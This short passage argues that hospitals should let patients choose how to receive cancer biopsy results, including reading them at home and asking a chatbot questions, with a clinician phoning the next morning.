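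A hospital should make sure that a person is available to tell patients they have cancer, even if software reads biopsies better than pathologists do. But it would be wrong to make every patient wait for that conversation. If a man's result is ready on Friday evening and his appointment isn't until Thursday, he may prefer to read it at home with his wife and ask a chatbot his questions. Staff can ask him before the biopsy how he wants to hear. If he chooses to read the result himself, a clinician who understands the diagnosis should still phone him the next morning.
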